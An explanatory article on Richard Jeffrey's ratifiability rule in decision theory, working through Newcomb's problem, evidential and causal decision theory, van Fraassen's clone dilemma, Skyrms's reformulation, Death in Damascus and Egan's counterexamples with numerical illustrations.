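# Ratificationism: Richard Jeffrey's rule to choose only acts you would still endorse

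## Newcomb's problem and Jeffrey's rule

Ratificationism is the doctrine that you should choose an act only if it still looks best once you suppose that you have decided on it. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) proposed it in 1983, in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*, to repair the theory of rational choice he had set out in the first edition, of 1965. That theory makes no use of the notion of a cause. Because of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, many philosophers, including Jeffrey, had come to believe that following the theory sometimes means choosing the wrong act.

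### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you arrived, a reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. You know all of this, and you care only about the money.

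| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Decision theorists call an act dominant if it does better in every state of the world, and rejecting a dominant act seems foolish. But the predictor is usually right, so most people who take one box leave with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000.

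Dominance reasoning can't settle the matter alone, because it sometimes leads to plainly bad choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. As Schwarz explains in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, theorists who require probabilistic independence (the act is no evidence about the state) end up with one theory of choice, and those who require causal independence (the act has no effect on the state) end up with another. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice.

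### What each theory computes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. Jeffrey called this figure the act's desirability. Writing K for the possible states of the world,

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A & K)

where P(K | A) is the probability of the state given the act and V(A & K) is the worth of doing A when K holds. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Then

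V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and a follower of EDT takes one box. The predictor's skill matters less here than one might think. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later chapter on these problems, points out that one-boxing already has the higher desirability if the million is more than a thousandth likelier given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A predictor who is right 50.1% of the time would do.

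Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act that you expect to cause the best results. Its followers weigh the states that the act cannot influence by their unconditional probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K)

Let p be your probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Then U(one box) is 1,000,000p, and U(two boxes) is 1,000,000p + 1,000. The second is higher by exactly 1,000 whatever p is, because nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, gives the two-boxer's reason as a conditional: "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Lewis grants that one-boxers tend to end up rich, and the title is the question with which they taunt two-boxers.

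### Why this troubled Jeffrey

Jeffrey agreed with the two-boxers about the boxes. His difficulty was with the causal notions that their theory needed.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best known before Jeffrey's, weighted states by their unconditional probabilities. That works only if your acts don't affect the states you use to describe the problem. Jeffrey used conditional probabilities instead, so the student's exam needs no special care. Passing is more likely given studying than given not studying, so studying ranks higher, without any assumption that studying *causes* passing. According to Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey saw the absence of causal notions as one of the theory's main virtues.

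There was also a practical gain, because desirability is the same however you divide up the states. If you redraw Newcomb's table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", V is still 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. U, by contrast, depends on how you divide the states. If you weight the redrawn columns by their unconditional probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, U gives the same figures as V, and CDT would recommend taking one box. A causal decision theorist will object that these are the wrong columns, because your act affects whether the predictor turns out to be right. That is true, but it is a causal judgment, and you have to make it before you can use the formula. Skyrms (1990), who works with this version of CDT in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, acknowledges that picking out the states takes "a further exercise of causal judgment". Other versions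 don't need a special choice of states, but their defenders bring in causal relations elsewhere, for instance through conditionals about what would happen if you acted.

Jeffrey wanted a theory that used only probabilities and desirabilities, as his 1965 theory did, but told you to take both boxes.

### Screening off

His way of getting one starts from the source of the correlation. Your choice doesn't produce the prediction, and the prediction doesn't produce your choice. On the usual way of filling in the story, something about you, which the predictor detected, lies behind both. Once you know about a common source of that kind, its symptoms may have nothing left to tell you. The term for this is screening off: X screens off Y from Z when, once you know X, Y carries no further information about Z. In symbols,

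P(Z | X & Y) = P(Z | X)

Jeffrey's chapter gives a numerical example based on a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. The hypothesis is that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, with no causal path from the smoking to the cancer. In the example, a smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. A smoker with the good form has a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. If you are a smoker and give yourself a 30% chance of having the bad form, continuing to smoke is alarming news, because your probability of cancer is about 9.3% given that you continue and 2.5% given that you quit. But if you learn that you have the bad form, the probability is 20% whether you continue or quit. The gene screens off the smoking from the cancer, so you no longer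 have that reason to quit.

In Newcomb's problem you can't look up the relevant gene, but Jeffrey proposed that knowing your own decision could serve the same purpose.

### The rule

Jeffrey defines a decision as ratifiable if the act you decide on has the greatest desirability according to the probability matrix you think you would have on finally deciding for it. A probability matrix is a table that gives the probability of each state given each act. You have one such matrix now, while you are undecided. You would have another if you had decided to take one box, and a third if you had decided to take both. The old rule was to maximize desirability by the matrix you have now. Under the new rule, you test each option by the matrix you think you would have on deciding for it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes a version of the rule that Jeffrey called romantic: "Choose for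 the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Jeffrey's rule makes sense only if deciding on an act is different from performing it. Testing one-boxing requires asking what two-boxing would be worth given a final decision to take one box, so you must give some probability, however small, to deciding on one box and then taking two. Conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's system are ratios, P(p & q) divided by P(q), and if it were impossible to decide on one act and perform another, the ratio needed here would have a denominator of zero.

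An agent's final decision and his act can differ, though not often. In the passages Sobel quotes, Jeffrey discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each choose whether to confess. A prisoner who had decided to confess might die or suffer a cerebral hemorrhage first, and one who had decided to keep silent might confess anyway after somebody slipped him sodium pentothal. Changing your mind doesn't count, because the supposition is about your *final* decision. Jeffrey's agent is nearly certain to do what he has decided to do, and the test depends on how he would evaluate the rare case in which he doesn't.

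### Testing the two options

We assume that slips are so rare that the predictor's 90% accuracy holds for decisions as well as acts, and that any slip would be unrelated to the prediction.

If your final decision is to take one box, the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing is 0.9. It remains 0.9 even if your hand then slips and you take both boxes, because the slip is no evidence about what the predictor foresaw. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. Having decided on one box, you would rate taking both higher, so one-boxing fails the test.

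Now suppose the agent's final decision is to take both boxes. The probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing is then 0.1, again regardless of which act the agent goes on to perform. Taking one box has an expected value of 100,000, and taking both has an expected value of 101,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and Jeffrey's rule selects it because it is the only option that is.

| What you suppose | Probability of the million if you take one box | Probability of the million if you take both | Worth of one box | Worth of two boxes |
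|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decision yet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| A final decision for one box | 0.9 | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| A final decision for both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

The first row is EDT's calculation. Its two figures reappear below, the 900,000 in the second row and the 101,000 in the third, so a follower of EDT is in effect comparing the two acts under different suppositions. Under Jeffrey's rule you compare acts only within a row. (Skyrms later wrote the condition as U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B, where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B computed with the beliefs you would have on supposing that you choose A.) A one-boxer will still point to the gap between 900,000 and 101,000, but under the rule it no longer counts as a reason for taking one box.

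In each of the lower two rows, the probability of the million is the same for both acts, so the dominant act must have the higher expected utility. The probabilities are equal because the decision screens off the act from the prediction, meaning that once you suppose the decision, the act that follows does not change the probability of either prediction. Jeffrey assumed that the agent's beliefs meet this condition. The definition of ratifiability does not guarantee it, and Jeffrey came to accept that in some cases it fails and the rule then picks the wrong act.

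The student's case shows that the rule doesn't cut every link between acts and states. Let passing be worth 100 and the effort of studying subtract 10, with a 90% chance of passing for those who study and a 30% chance for those who don't. Suppose the student has finally decided not to study. If he studied after all, his chance of passing would still be 90%, so studying is worth 80 to him and not studying is worth 30. The figures are the same if he has decided to study. The decision leaves the link between studying and passing intact, so the new rule agrees with the old one, as Jeffrey said it would in ordinary cases.

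Jeffrey's own main illustration was the prisoner's dilemma. Both prisoners serve four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each sees his own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so silence has a desirability of nearly −1 and confession nearly −4, and under the old rule both stay silent. Now suppose that once a prisoner has made a final decision, what he actually does gives him no further evidence about his partner. If he has decided to confess, confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10. If he has decided to stay silent, confessing is worth about 0 and silence about −1. Confession is therefore ratifiable and silence is not, as Jeffrey wanted.

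Each of these problems has only one ratifiable option. For problems with several, Joyce's entry describes the full procedure, in which the agent first rules out the unratifiable acts and then maximizes expected utility among the rest.

Jeffrey's rule led to three disputes. The first is whether the rule avoids causal notions or whether its assumption about slips reintroduces them. The second is whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, accepts only ratifiable acts as rational choices, while Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, thinks an agent can rationally choose an act that she knows she will regret. The third is whether EDT and CDT agree, with or without Jeffrey's rule, for an agent who knows what it will choose.

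## Whether the rule can do without causal notions

On paper, Jeffrey's rule contains nothing causal. With a* for the final decision to do a, the test is that, for every alternative b,

V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*)

where V(b | a*) is the desirability of b once you have conditioned on a*. Everything in the formula is a probability or a desirability. Sobel, who writes the rule this way, counts the separate decision as the only new notion in it. That is a cheap addition if it secures two-boxing without CDT's causal judgments.

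In 1981 Jeffrey still thought that the rule solved the Newcomb-like problems, but he had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the second edition of his book. In its opening pages he promises the right solutions in many of the troublesome cases, but adds "alas! not all", which Sobel thinks was inserted at the last minute. Jeffrey was persuaded by a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

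### A clone who slips when you slip

Van Fraassen's case is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other prisoner is your clone. Jeffrey's rule requires that you could fail to carry out a decision, but whatever would stop you from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the clone too. So even when you suppose that you have made a particular decision, your act is still evidence about what the clone does.

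Let your utility be 11 if you confess and the clone stays silent, 10 if both of you stay silent, 1 if both confess, and 0 if you alone stay silent. The probabilities that follow are only an illustration. Suppose you have finally decided to confess. If you do confess, the probability that the clone confesses too is 0.99. If you slip and stay silent, the probability that the clone is silent too is 0.9. Then

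worth of confessing = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

worth of silence = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

and confessing fails the test. Now suppose you have decided to stay silent, with the same probabilities in mirror image. Silence is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and a slip into confessing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.0. Silence is the only ratifiable act. That is the verdict of the old rule, which the new one was supposed to overturn, and confessing is still better by 1 whatever the clone does.

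The slips could match much less closely and silence would still come out ahead. With these utilities, silence is better whenever the clone's silence is more than ten percentage points likelier given your silence than given your confession. If you have decided to confess, any value above 0.11 would be enough in place of the 0.9.

Jeffrey called this variant more plausible than his own version of the dilemma. Sobel doubts that, because the only slips that count are those caused by things like strokes or truth drugs, and it is hard to see why you would expect your clone to have a stroke exactly when you do. But he also thinks the implausibility doesn't matter, since the case is possible and the rule gets it wrong. He adds a case of his own in which the correlation arises more naturally.

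A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes a subliminal POPCORN signal on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn to buy. And he is nearly sure that he will go for popcorn only if the signal affects him, so his going would be strong evidence that there is some. Still, he is nearly sure there is none, so he should stay in his seat.

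Sobel's argument is qualitative, but numbers can again illustrate it. Popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, staying put when there was popcorn −1, and staying put when there was none 0. "Nearly sure" means a probability of 0.99. If the man has decided to go, a stroke that keeps him in his seat has nothing to do with the vendor's stock, so popcorn is likely whether he goes or stays, and going passes even though it is foolish. If he has decided to stay but finds himself walking to the lobby anyway, the most likely explanation is the signal. Given a decision to stay, then, going is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and staying is worth −0.01, so the sensible act, staying, fails.

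### Skyrms's definition

One response is that Jeffrey had the right idea and the wrong formula. Skyrms says that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely within his own system, and supplies a definition that drops the separate decisions and conditions on the act itself:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(B & K)

A passes if no alternative scores higher than A does by this formula. The states K must be things that your act doesn't influence.

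In the clone case, the states are the clone's two acts. Slips are rare, so the probability that the clone does what you do is about 0.99. If you suppose that you confess, the probability that the clone stays silent is about 0.01, and you use that same probability to work out what your own silence would have been worth.

| What you suppose | Silence, Jeffrey's test | Confessing, Jeffrey's test | Silence, Skyrms's test | Confessing, Skyrms's test |
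|---|---|---|---|---|
| You choose to confess | 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| You choose silence | 9.9 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 10.9 |

Confessing passes Skyrms's test and silence fails it, as Jeffrey wanted, but the result depends on picking the right states. If you use "the clone does what I do" and "the clone does the opposite" instead, confessing fails again. Given that you confess, the first of these states has probability 0.99, so silence gets 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 against 1.1 for confessing. As with the redrawn columns in Newcomb's problem, ruling those states out takes a causal judgment. Skyrms thinks even listing the acts involves a causal judgment, because you have to know which propositions you can make true.

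One can't avoid the judgment by using V everywhere, because V(B | A) would need the probability of a state given that you do both A and B, which is undefined when you can't do both. Jeffrey's slips make this probability defined but leave open what the slip is evidence of. Skyrms instead holds the states fixed, but then someone has to say which things to hold fixed. *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (Shin 1991) formalizes Jeffrey's notion and shows that one can get the same structure more directly from an agent's beliefs about what would be the case if she acted otherwise. Those beliefs are closely related to the conditionals that many causal decision theorists start from.

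Skyrms uses the definition to prove that, in one sense, aiming at a ratifiable act can't lead you to a bad one. The proof concerns an agent who deliberates from time 0 to time 1, when she becomes certain that she will do A. If her probabilities for the states conditional on the acts change continuously, and A is ratifiable throughout some final interval before time 1, however short, then A maximizes causal expected utility at time 1.

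The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other act B had higher causal expected utility than A at time 1. The agent is certain of A at that time, and conditioning on what you are certain of changes nothing, so U(B | A) would exceed U(A | A). By continuity, the same would be true just before time 1. But A was ratifiable then, so U(B | A) could not have exceeded U(A | A).

The theorem is about the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, so it is only partly reassuring. In the popcorn case both acts pass Skyrms's test. Given that the man goes, going is worth 9.8 and staying −0.99; given that he stays, staying is worth −0.01 and going −9.8. If he somehow becomes certain that he will go, he will by then be almost certain of popcorn, and going will maximize causal expected utility given his new beliefs. The theorem holds, but it doesn't imply that he should stay in his seat. Choosing the ratifiable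 act with the greater desirability would send him to the lobby. The causal expected utilities he can compute at the start do favor staying. If he gives himself a 1% chance of going, his probability of popcorn is about 0.02, so going is worth about −9.6 and staying −0.02.

Skyrms concludes that you can skip the ratifiability test. Stating it already requires the causal judgments that separate acts from states, and once you have those, "one can recover choiceworthiness most simply as maximum Savage expected utility", which here means U. He values ratifiability for other reasons, mainly its connections with deliberation and with equilibrium in game theory. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, likewise grants that ratifiability is interesting but denies that CDT needs it as an extra screen against counterexamples.

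### Jeffrey's second attempt

Jeffrey didn't adopt that solution. In a note to his later chapter on decision, he says that the 1983 criterion failed in certain cases and that he reformulated it in papers of 1988 and 1993. As the chapter presents it, the new approach is an attempt to explain in purely probabilistic terms what it is to treat one thing as the cause of another.

A correlation at a single moment can't show which of two things promotes the other, because it is symmetric. If studying makes passing likelier, then passing makes it likelier that you studied. Jeffrey therefore looks at how your probabilities change while you deliberate. You treat X as promoting Y if the probabilities of Y given X and of Y given not-X stay constant while your probability for X goes up and down. He calls this constancy rigidity. The student has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 30% chance if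 he doesn't. When his probability of studying is 0.5, the probability that he studied, given that he passes, is 0.75. When his probability of studying rises to 0.9, that conditional probability rises to about 0.96, but the 90% and the 30% don't change, so he treats studying as the cause of passing.

In Newcomb's problem, something else stays constant. Jeffrey suggests imagining that you and the predictor draw separately from one urn, which holds "one box" and "two boxes" tickets in an unknown proportion. The urn represents whatever about you underlies both the choice and the prediction. At first you consider every proportion equally likely, so the probability that the opaque box is empty is 2/3 if you take both boxes and 1/3 if you take one. As you lean toward one option, you move toward believing that all the tickets are for that option, and your choice gives you less new information about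 the urn. After t units of deliberation, the two probabilities differ by 1/(t + 3).

One-boxing has the higher desirability only while the gap is more than a thousandth. At t = 997 you are indifferent, and after that you prefer both boxes, whichever way you were leaning. By then you are 99.9% sure what you will do. So the old formula V gives the causal verdict late in deliberation, and because it does so without any slips, van Fraassen's objection does not apply.

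The model relies on the correlation fading as you become surer of your choice. If the urn can hold only one sort of ticket, your act and the prediction must agree, the gap stays at its maximum, and taking one box has the higher V until you decide. Jeffrey found that premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

### Too many probabilities

In the same chapter Jeffrey goes further and questions whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. Let A be taking both boxes and B the opaque box's being empty, and write

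p = P(B | A), p′ = P(B | not A), q = P(A | B)

There are two ways to write the probability that both A and B hold, and two ways to write the probability that B holds and A doesn't:

p · P(A) = q · P(B)

p′ · P(not A) = (1 − q) · P(B)

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives

P(A) / P(not A) = qp′ / ((1 − q)p)

The right-hand side contains only the correlations between choices and predictions, so fixing those also fixes the odds that you will take both boxes. With p = q = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, the odds are 0.09 to 0.09, or even, before you begin to deliberate. If q is 0.99 instead, they are 11 to 1 in favor of two-boxing. If you hold all three numbers fixed, you can't move toward a decision without contradicting yourself.

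The natural answer is that the story fixes only p and p′, the predictor's record with each sort of chooser, and that q can vary. Jeffrey agrees that ordinary decision problems work like this. But this is the student's pattern, and by the rigidity test, an agent who keeps p and p′ fixed as her inclination changes is treating her choice as the cause of what is in the box. One-boxing would be sensible for someone who believed that. If she doesn't believe it, p and p′ have to shift during deliberation, and she can't rely on the desirabilities she computed from their initial values to decide what to do.

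Jeffrey's diagnosis is clearest for the smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis about the gene. On that hypothesis, her genes have already given her either a 90% or a 50% chance of continuing, and she can't choose which. She isn't making up her mind so much as "trying to discover how it is already made up". Jeffrey still thinks she would be foolish to quit, but he treats this as a preference about how a gamble comes out. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, where each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

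If Newcomb problems are bogus, Jeffrey says, desirability stays constant during deliberation in every genuine decision problem and is an adequate figure of merit. The 1965 theory then doesn't need ratifiability to repair it. Jeffrey seems to have kept this new view. Fitelson (2005), in *Subjective Probability*, a review of Jeffrey's last book, describes him as renouncing in its final pages much of what he had been saying about Newcomb's problem for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey concedes in a footnote to that book that ratification doesn't bring EDT into line with CDT in every case.

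### Joyce's reply

Joyce replied in 2007 that Jeffrey was wrong to give up on Newcomb problems and that the ratifiability rule had always relied on causal notions. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is a prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin, which he analyzes with a causal graph. The prisoners' shared psychology affects your act through your decision, so your decision screens off your act from your twin's. You can therefore face a real choice even though your act and your twin's are correlated.

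Van Fraassen's clone case adds to this picture a route from a common source to your act that bypasses your decision. If you regard the act as under your control, you won't believe in such a route. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price set out the condition Joyce uses for control, which is that the probability of A is 1 given that you decide on A. This condition rules out slips, and therefore correlated slips. But it also leaves Jeffrey's test with nothing to condition on, because "decided to confess and stayed silent" has probability zero.

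You could follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey and treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. You would still have to say how likely the clone is to stay silent, given that you decided to confess but stayed silent. Confessing is ratifiable if you say 0.01 but not if you say 0.9. The reason for saying 0.01 is that your silence wouldn't affect the clone, but a strict evidentialist isn't entitled to that reason because it is causal. Joyce's point about the rule therefore holds against the 1983 version.

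Jeffrey's answer for the later version is that an agent's causal beliefs just are facts about which of her conditional probabilities stay constant. He writes that causal talk "does no work in the matter commented upon". If so, he has analyzed causal judgments in terms of probabilities, but he hasn't done without them. The agent still needs to know whether her acts or the contents of the urn anchor the constant probabilities.

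Joyce answers the argument from fixed odds by appealing to what he calls evidential autonomy. A deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she already had about what she would do. Joyce's reason, which he takes from the philosopher David Velleman, is that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. If becoming confident that she will take both boxes makes it true that she will, then her confidence is itself evidence that she will. In Joyce's model, her confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks to her, and she has decided once she is certain. So the even odds in Jeffrey's calculation are the agent's odds before she deliberates, and she need not keep them afterward. As she approaches certainty that she will take both boxes, some of the correlations she started with have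 to change, and she is free to let them change.

This makes a decision a kind of belief, which not everyone will accept. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent can't assign probabilities to the acts she is deliberating about, and on that view she can't have the odds Jeffrey uses. Liu and Price argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely about words. Joyce counts as a belief what Ramsey would have counted as an intention, and both think that the agent's relation to her present options differs from her relation to ordinary matters of fact.

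Joyce limits the principle to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend on her decision alone. It doesn't cover acts that will result from later deliberation, so it applies to someone reaching for the boxes but not to a smoker wondering whether she will still be off cigarettes next year. Jeffrey had good reason to find the smoker's predicament more believable, since he wrote of "those of us who have repeatedly 'quit'".

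## Whether it can be rational to choose an unratifiable act

In some decision problems no act passes Jeffrey's test, so a rule that permits only ratifiable acts permits nothing in those problems. Skyrms's definition, which compares U(A | A) with U(B | A), has the same problem.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their 1978 version at length. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment was in Aleppo all along. Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if he is in the city listed in the book.

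Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city people choose. If the man supposes he goes to Aleppo, the book probably names Aleppo, so Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9. If he supposes he stays in Damascus, the figures are reversed. Neither act is ratifiable, because choosing either one is evidence that the other would have been better. This problem is called decision instability.

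Harper, Paul Weirich and Sobel all hold that a rational agent chooses only ratifiable acts. To give the man a ratifiable option, Harper lets him toss a coin. A mixed act like this, which leaves the choice to a chance device with set probabilities, can be ratifiable even when neither city is. If Death can foresee that the man will toss but not how the coin will land, then, given the toss, the book is equally likely to name either city. Each city is then worth 0.5, the same as the toss, so the toss is ratifiable. The same reasoning supports randomizing in games. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't, tossing your penny is ratifiable against an opponent who is good at predicting you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if both players toss, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by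 changing strategy alone.

Whether tossing a coin solves the problem depends on what Death can do. If he can predict the toss with 90% accuracy, tossing is worth only 0.1, while going straight to either city would be worth 0.5 because the book still names each city half the time. The toss therefore fails. In Weirich's version, Death punishes randomizing. If the man tosses a coin, Death ignores the book and finds him wherever he is, so the toss is worth 0 and fails again.

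Even a small fee makes the toss unratifiable. If the fee is 0.01, then given that the man tosses, the toss is worth 0.49 and going straight to either city is worth 0.5. No act is then ratifiable, although paying the fee would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 50%. The toss's being unratifiable looks like a bad reason to refuse the coin. Armendt has a more general worry about mixed acts, that one should be careful about solving a decision problem by adding options to it. The coin is an added option, since the man in the original story could only choose between the two cities.

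### Egan's cases

The philosopher Andy Egan used unstable problems to attack CDT. His *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007) describes Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he now thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, CDT recommends pressing. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational.

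Murder Lesion has the same structure and is easier to put numbers on. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. A hit would be very good for her and a miss very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has trained and expects she would hit. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt a murder and to miss when they fire, and most people who shoot have it.

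Egan sets the utilities at 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for refraining. Joyce, in his paper on regret, lowers the utility of a miss to −30 and adds that 20% of people in Mary's position have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. We assume that shooters with the lesion always miss and that shooters without it always hit.

Before she takes her own choice into account, Mary's probability of having the lesion is 0.2, so

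U(shoot) = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

and CDT recommends shooting. But 16% of people have the lesion and shoot, while 8% lack it and shoot. Given that Mary shoots, the probability of the lesion is therefore 0.16/0.24, or 2/3. Given that she refrains, it is 0.04/0.76, or about 0.053.

| What Mary supposes | Probability of the lesion | Worth of shooting | Worth of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her choice | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
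| She shoots | 0.667 | −16.7 | 0 |
| She refrains | 0.053 | 7.9 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable, and tossing a coin to decide may not be either. Suppose the toss would give Mary no evidence about the lesion. Then the probability of the lesion given the toss is still 0.2, so shooting is worth 2 and a fair toss only 1. Death's predictions make the two cities equally good for a man who tosses, but nothing similar makes Mary's options equally good.

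Egan objects that CDT tells Mary to do what she confidently expects to turn out worse. He concedes that some people don't find shooting clearly irrational, but says nearly everyone agrees that pressing the button is irrational.

Ratificationists seem able to answer Egan, since they do take account of what a choice would reveal. Egan considers a version called lexical ratificationism, which covers cases where nothing is ratifiable. *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post about the paper, explains that on this view one should never choose an unratifiable act when a ratifiable one is available, and should follow EDT when none is. This gives the verdict Egan wants about Mary, because V is −16.7 for shooting and 0 for refraining.

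He rejects it because of a case from the philosopher Anil Gupta, the Three-Option Smoking Lesion. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes, or not smoke. Cigar smokers tend to have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them than cigars, and not smoking much worse. Cigarette smokers tend to have one that would make cigars better for them than cigarettes, and not smoking much worse. People who don't smoke tend to be best off not smoking. The following utilities fit this case.

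| What you suppose | Worth of cigars | Worth of cigarettes | Worth of not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| You smoke cigars | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| You smoke cigarettes | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| You don't smoke | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Not smoking is the only ratifiable act, so lexical ratificationism recommends it. But suppose you are 90% sure you will smoke, and think you are equally likely to choose cigars or cigarettes. Then cigars and cigarettes are each worth 9.35 to you, and not smoking is worth 0.9. You can't tell which of the two you should smoke, but not smoking looks like a terrible idea.

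The blog post defends the ratificationist. In Gupta's case the evidence comes from your final decision, so leaning toward cigars shows nothing about your health. If you decide not to smoke because of the rule, that is strong evidence that you have neither condition and that not smoking is best for you. According to the post, Egan replies that a decision theory should also let us judge other people's choices. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that she should have given up smoking when giving it up would probably have done her great harm. I think the defense works for someone undecided who is about to be persuaded by the rule, but it doesn't make the rule a good standard for criticizing someone who wasn't persuaded.

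### Deliberating until the acts tie

Joyce doesn't think that CDT tells Mary to shoot on the strength of that initial 2. He holds that a rational agent uses all the relevant information she can get for free before she acts. Mary can notice at no cost that shooting looks good to her, which makes it likelier that she will shoot, and so likelier that she has the lesion. If the probabilities of the lesion given each act stay fixed, the worth of shooting depends on how likely she thinks she is to shoot:

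U(shoot) ≈ 7.9 − 24.6 × P(shoot)

She starts with P(shoot) at 0.24, where shooting is worth 2. Shooting looks better than refraining, so P(shoot) rises. If it rose to 0.5, shooting would be worth −4.4 and she would lean back toward refraining. She settles at about 0.32, where the probability of the lesion is 0.25 and both acts are worth 0. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief that further reflection on the expected utilities doesn't change.

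Joyce says Mary may do either at that point. If she shoots, she will come to think she probably has the lesion and wish she had refrained, but she will also wish she had shot if she refrains. She can foresee both regrets, but Joyce thinks they give her no further reason for or against either act, because her expected utilities already account for how likely and how bad a miss would be.

The same method deals with Gupta's case. Someone who is 90% sure she will smoke ends up undecided between cigars and cigarettes, which are each worth 9.5, while not smoking is worth 0. She may choose either, although neither is ratifiable.

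Unlike Joyce, Armendt doesn't require an agent to reach equilibrium before applying CDT. On his view, CDT applies at every moment of deliberation, using whatever beliefs she then has. Shooting is right if Mary has to act on her initial beliefs, but refraining is right if she has come to think that she probably has the lesion. According to Armendt, Egan mistakenly applies the advice that suited Mary's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed. Armendt also thinks that Egan stops the deliberation at an arbitrary point, because once Mary is inclined to refrain, she has evidence that she would hit if she shot. When deliberation takes time or effort and is clearly heading for a tie, he advises the agent to "just pick".

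Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. This argument has some force, because a two-boxer has already refused to treat bad news about the opaque box as a reason for leaving the $1,000 behind. But a two-boxer who finds that box empty is still glad to have taken both, whereas Mary, having shot, thinks that refraining would have been better. Two-boxing is ratifiable and shooting is not, so one can accept two-boxing and still be troubled by Mary's case. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* also denies that Egan has refuted CDT, but finds it a problem that CDT recommends unratifiable acts. To decide is to form an intention, and an intention to do something unratifiable looks like a mistake as soon as you have formed it.

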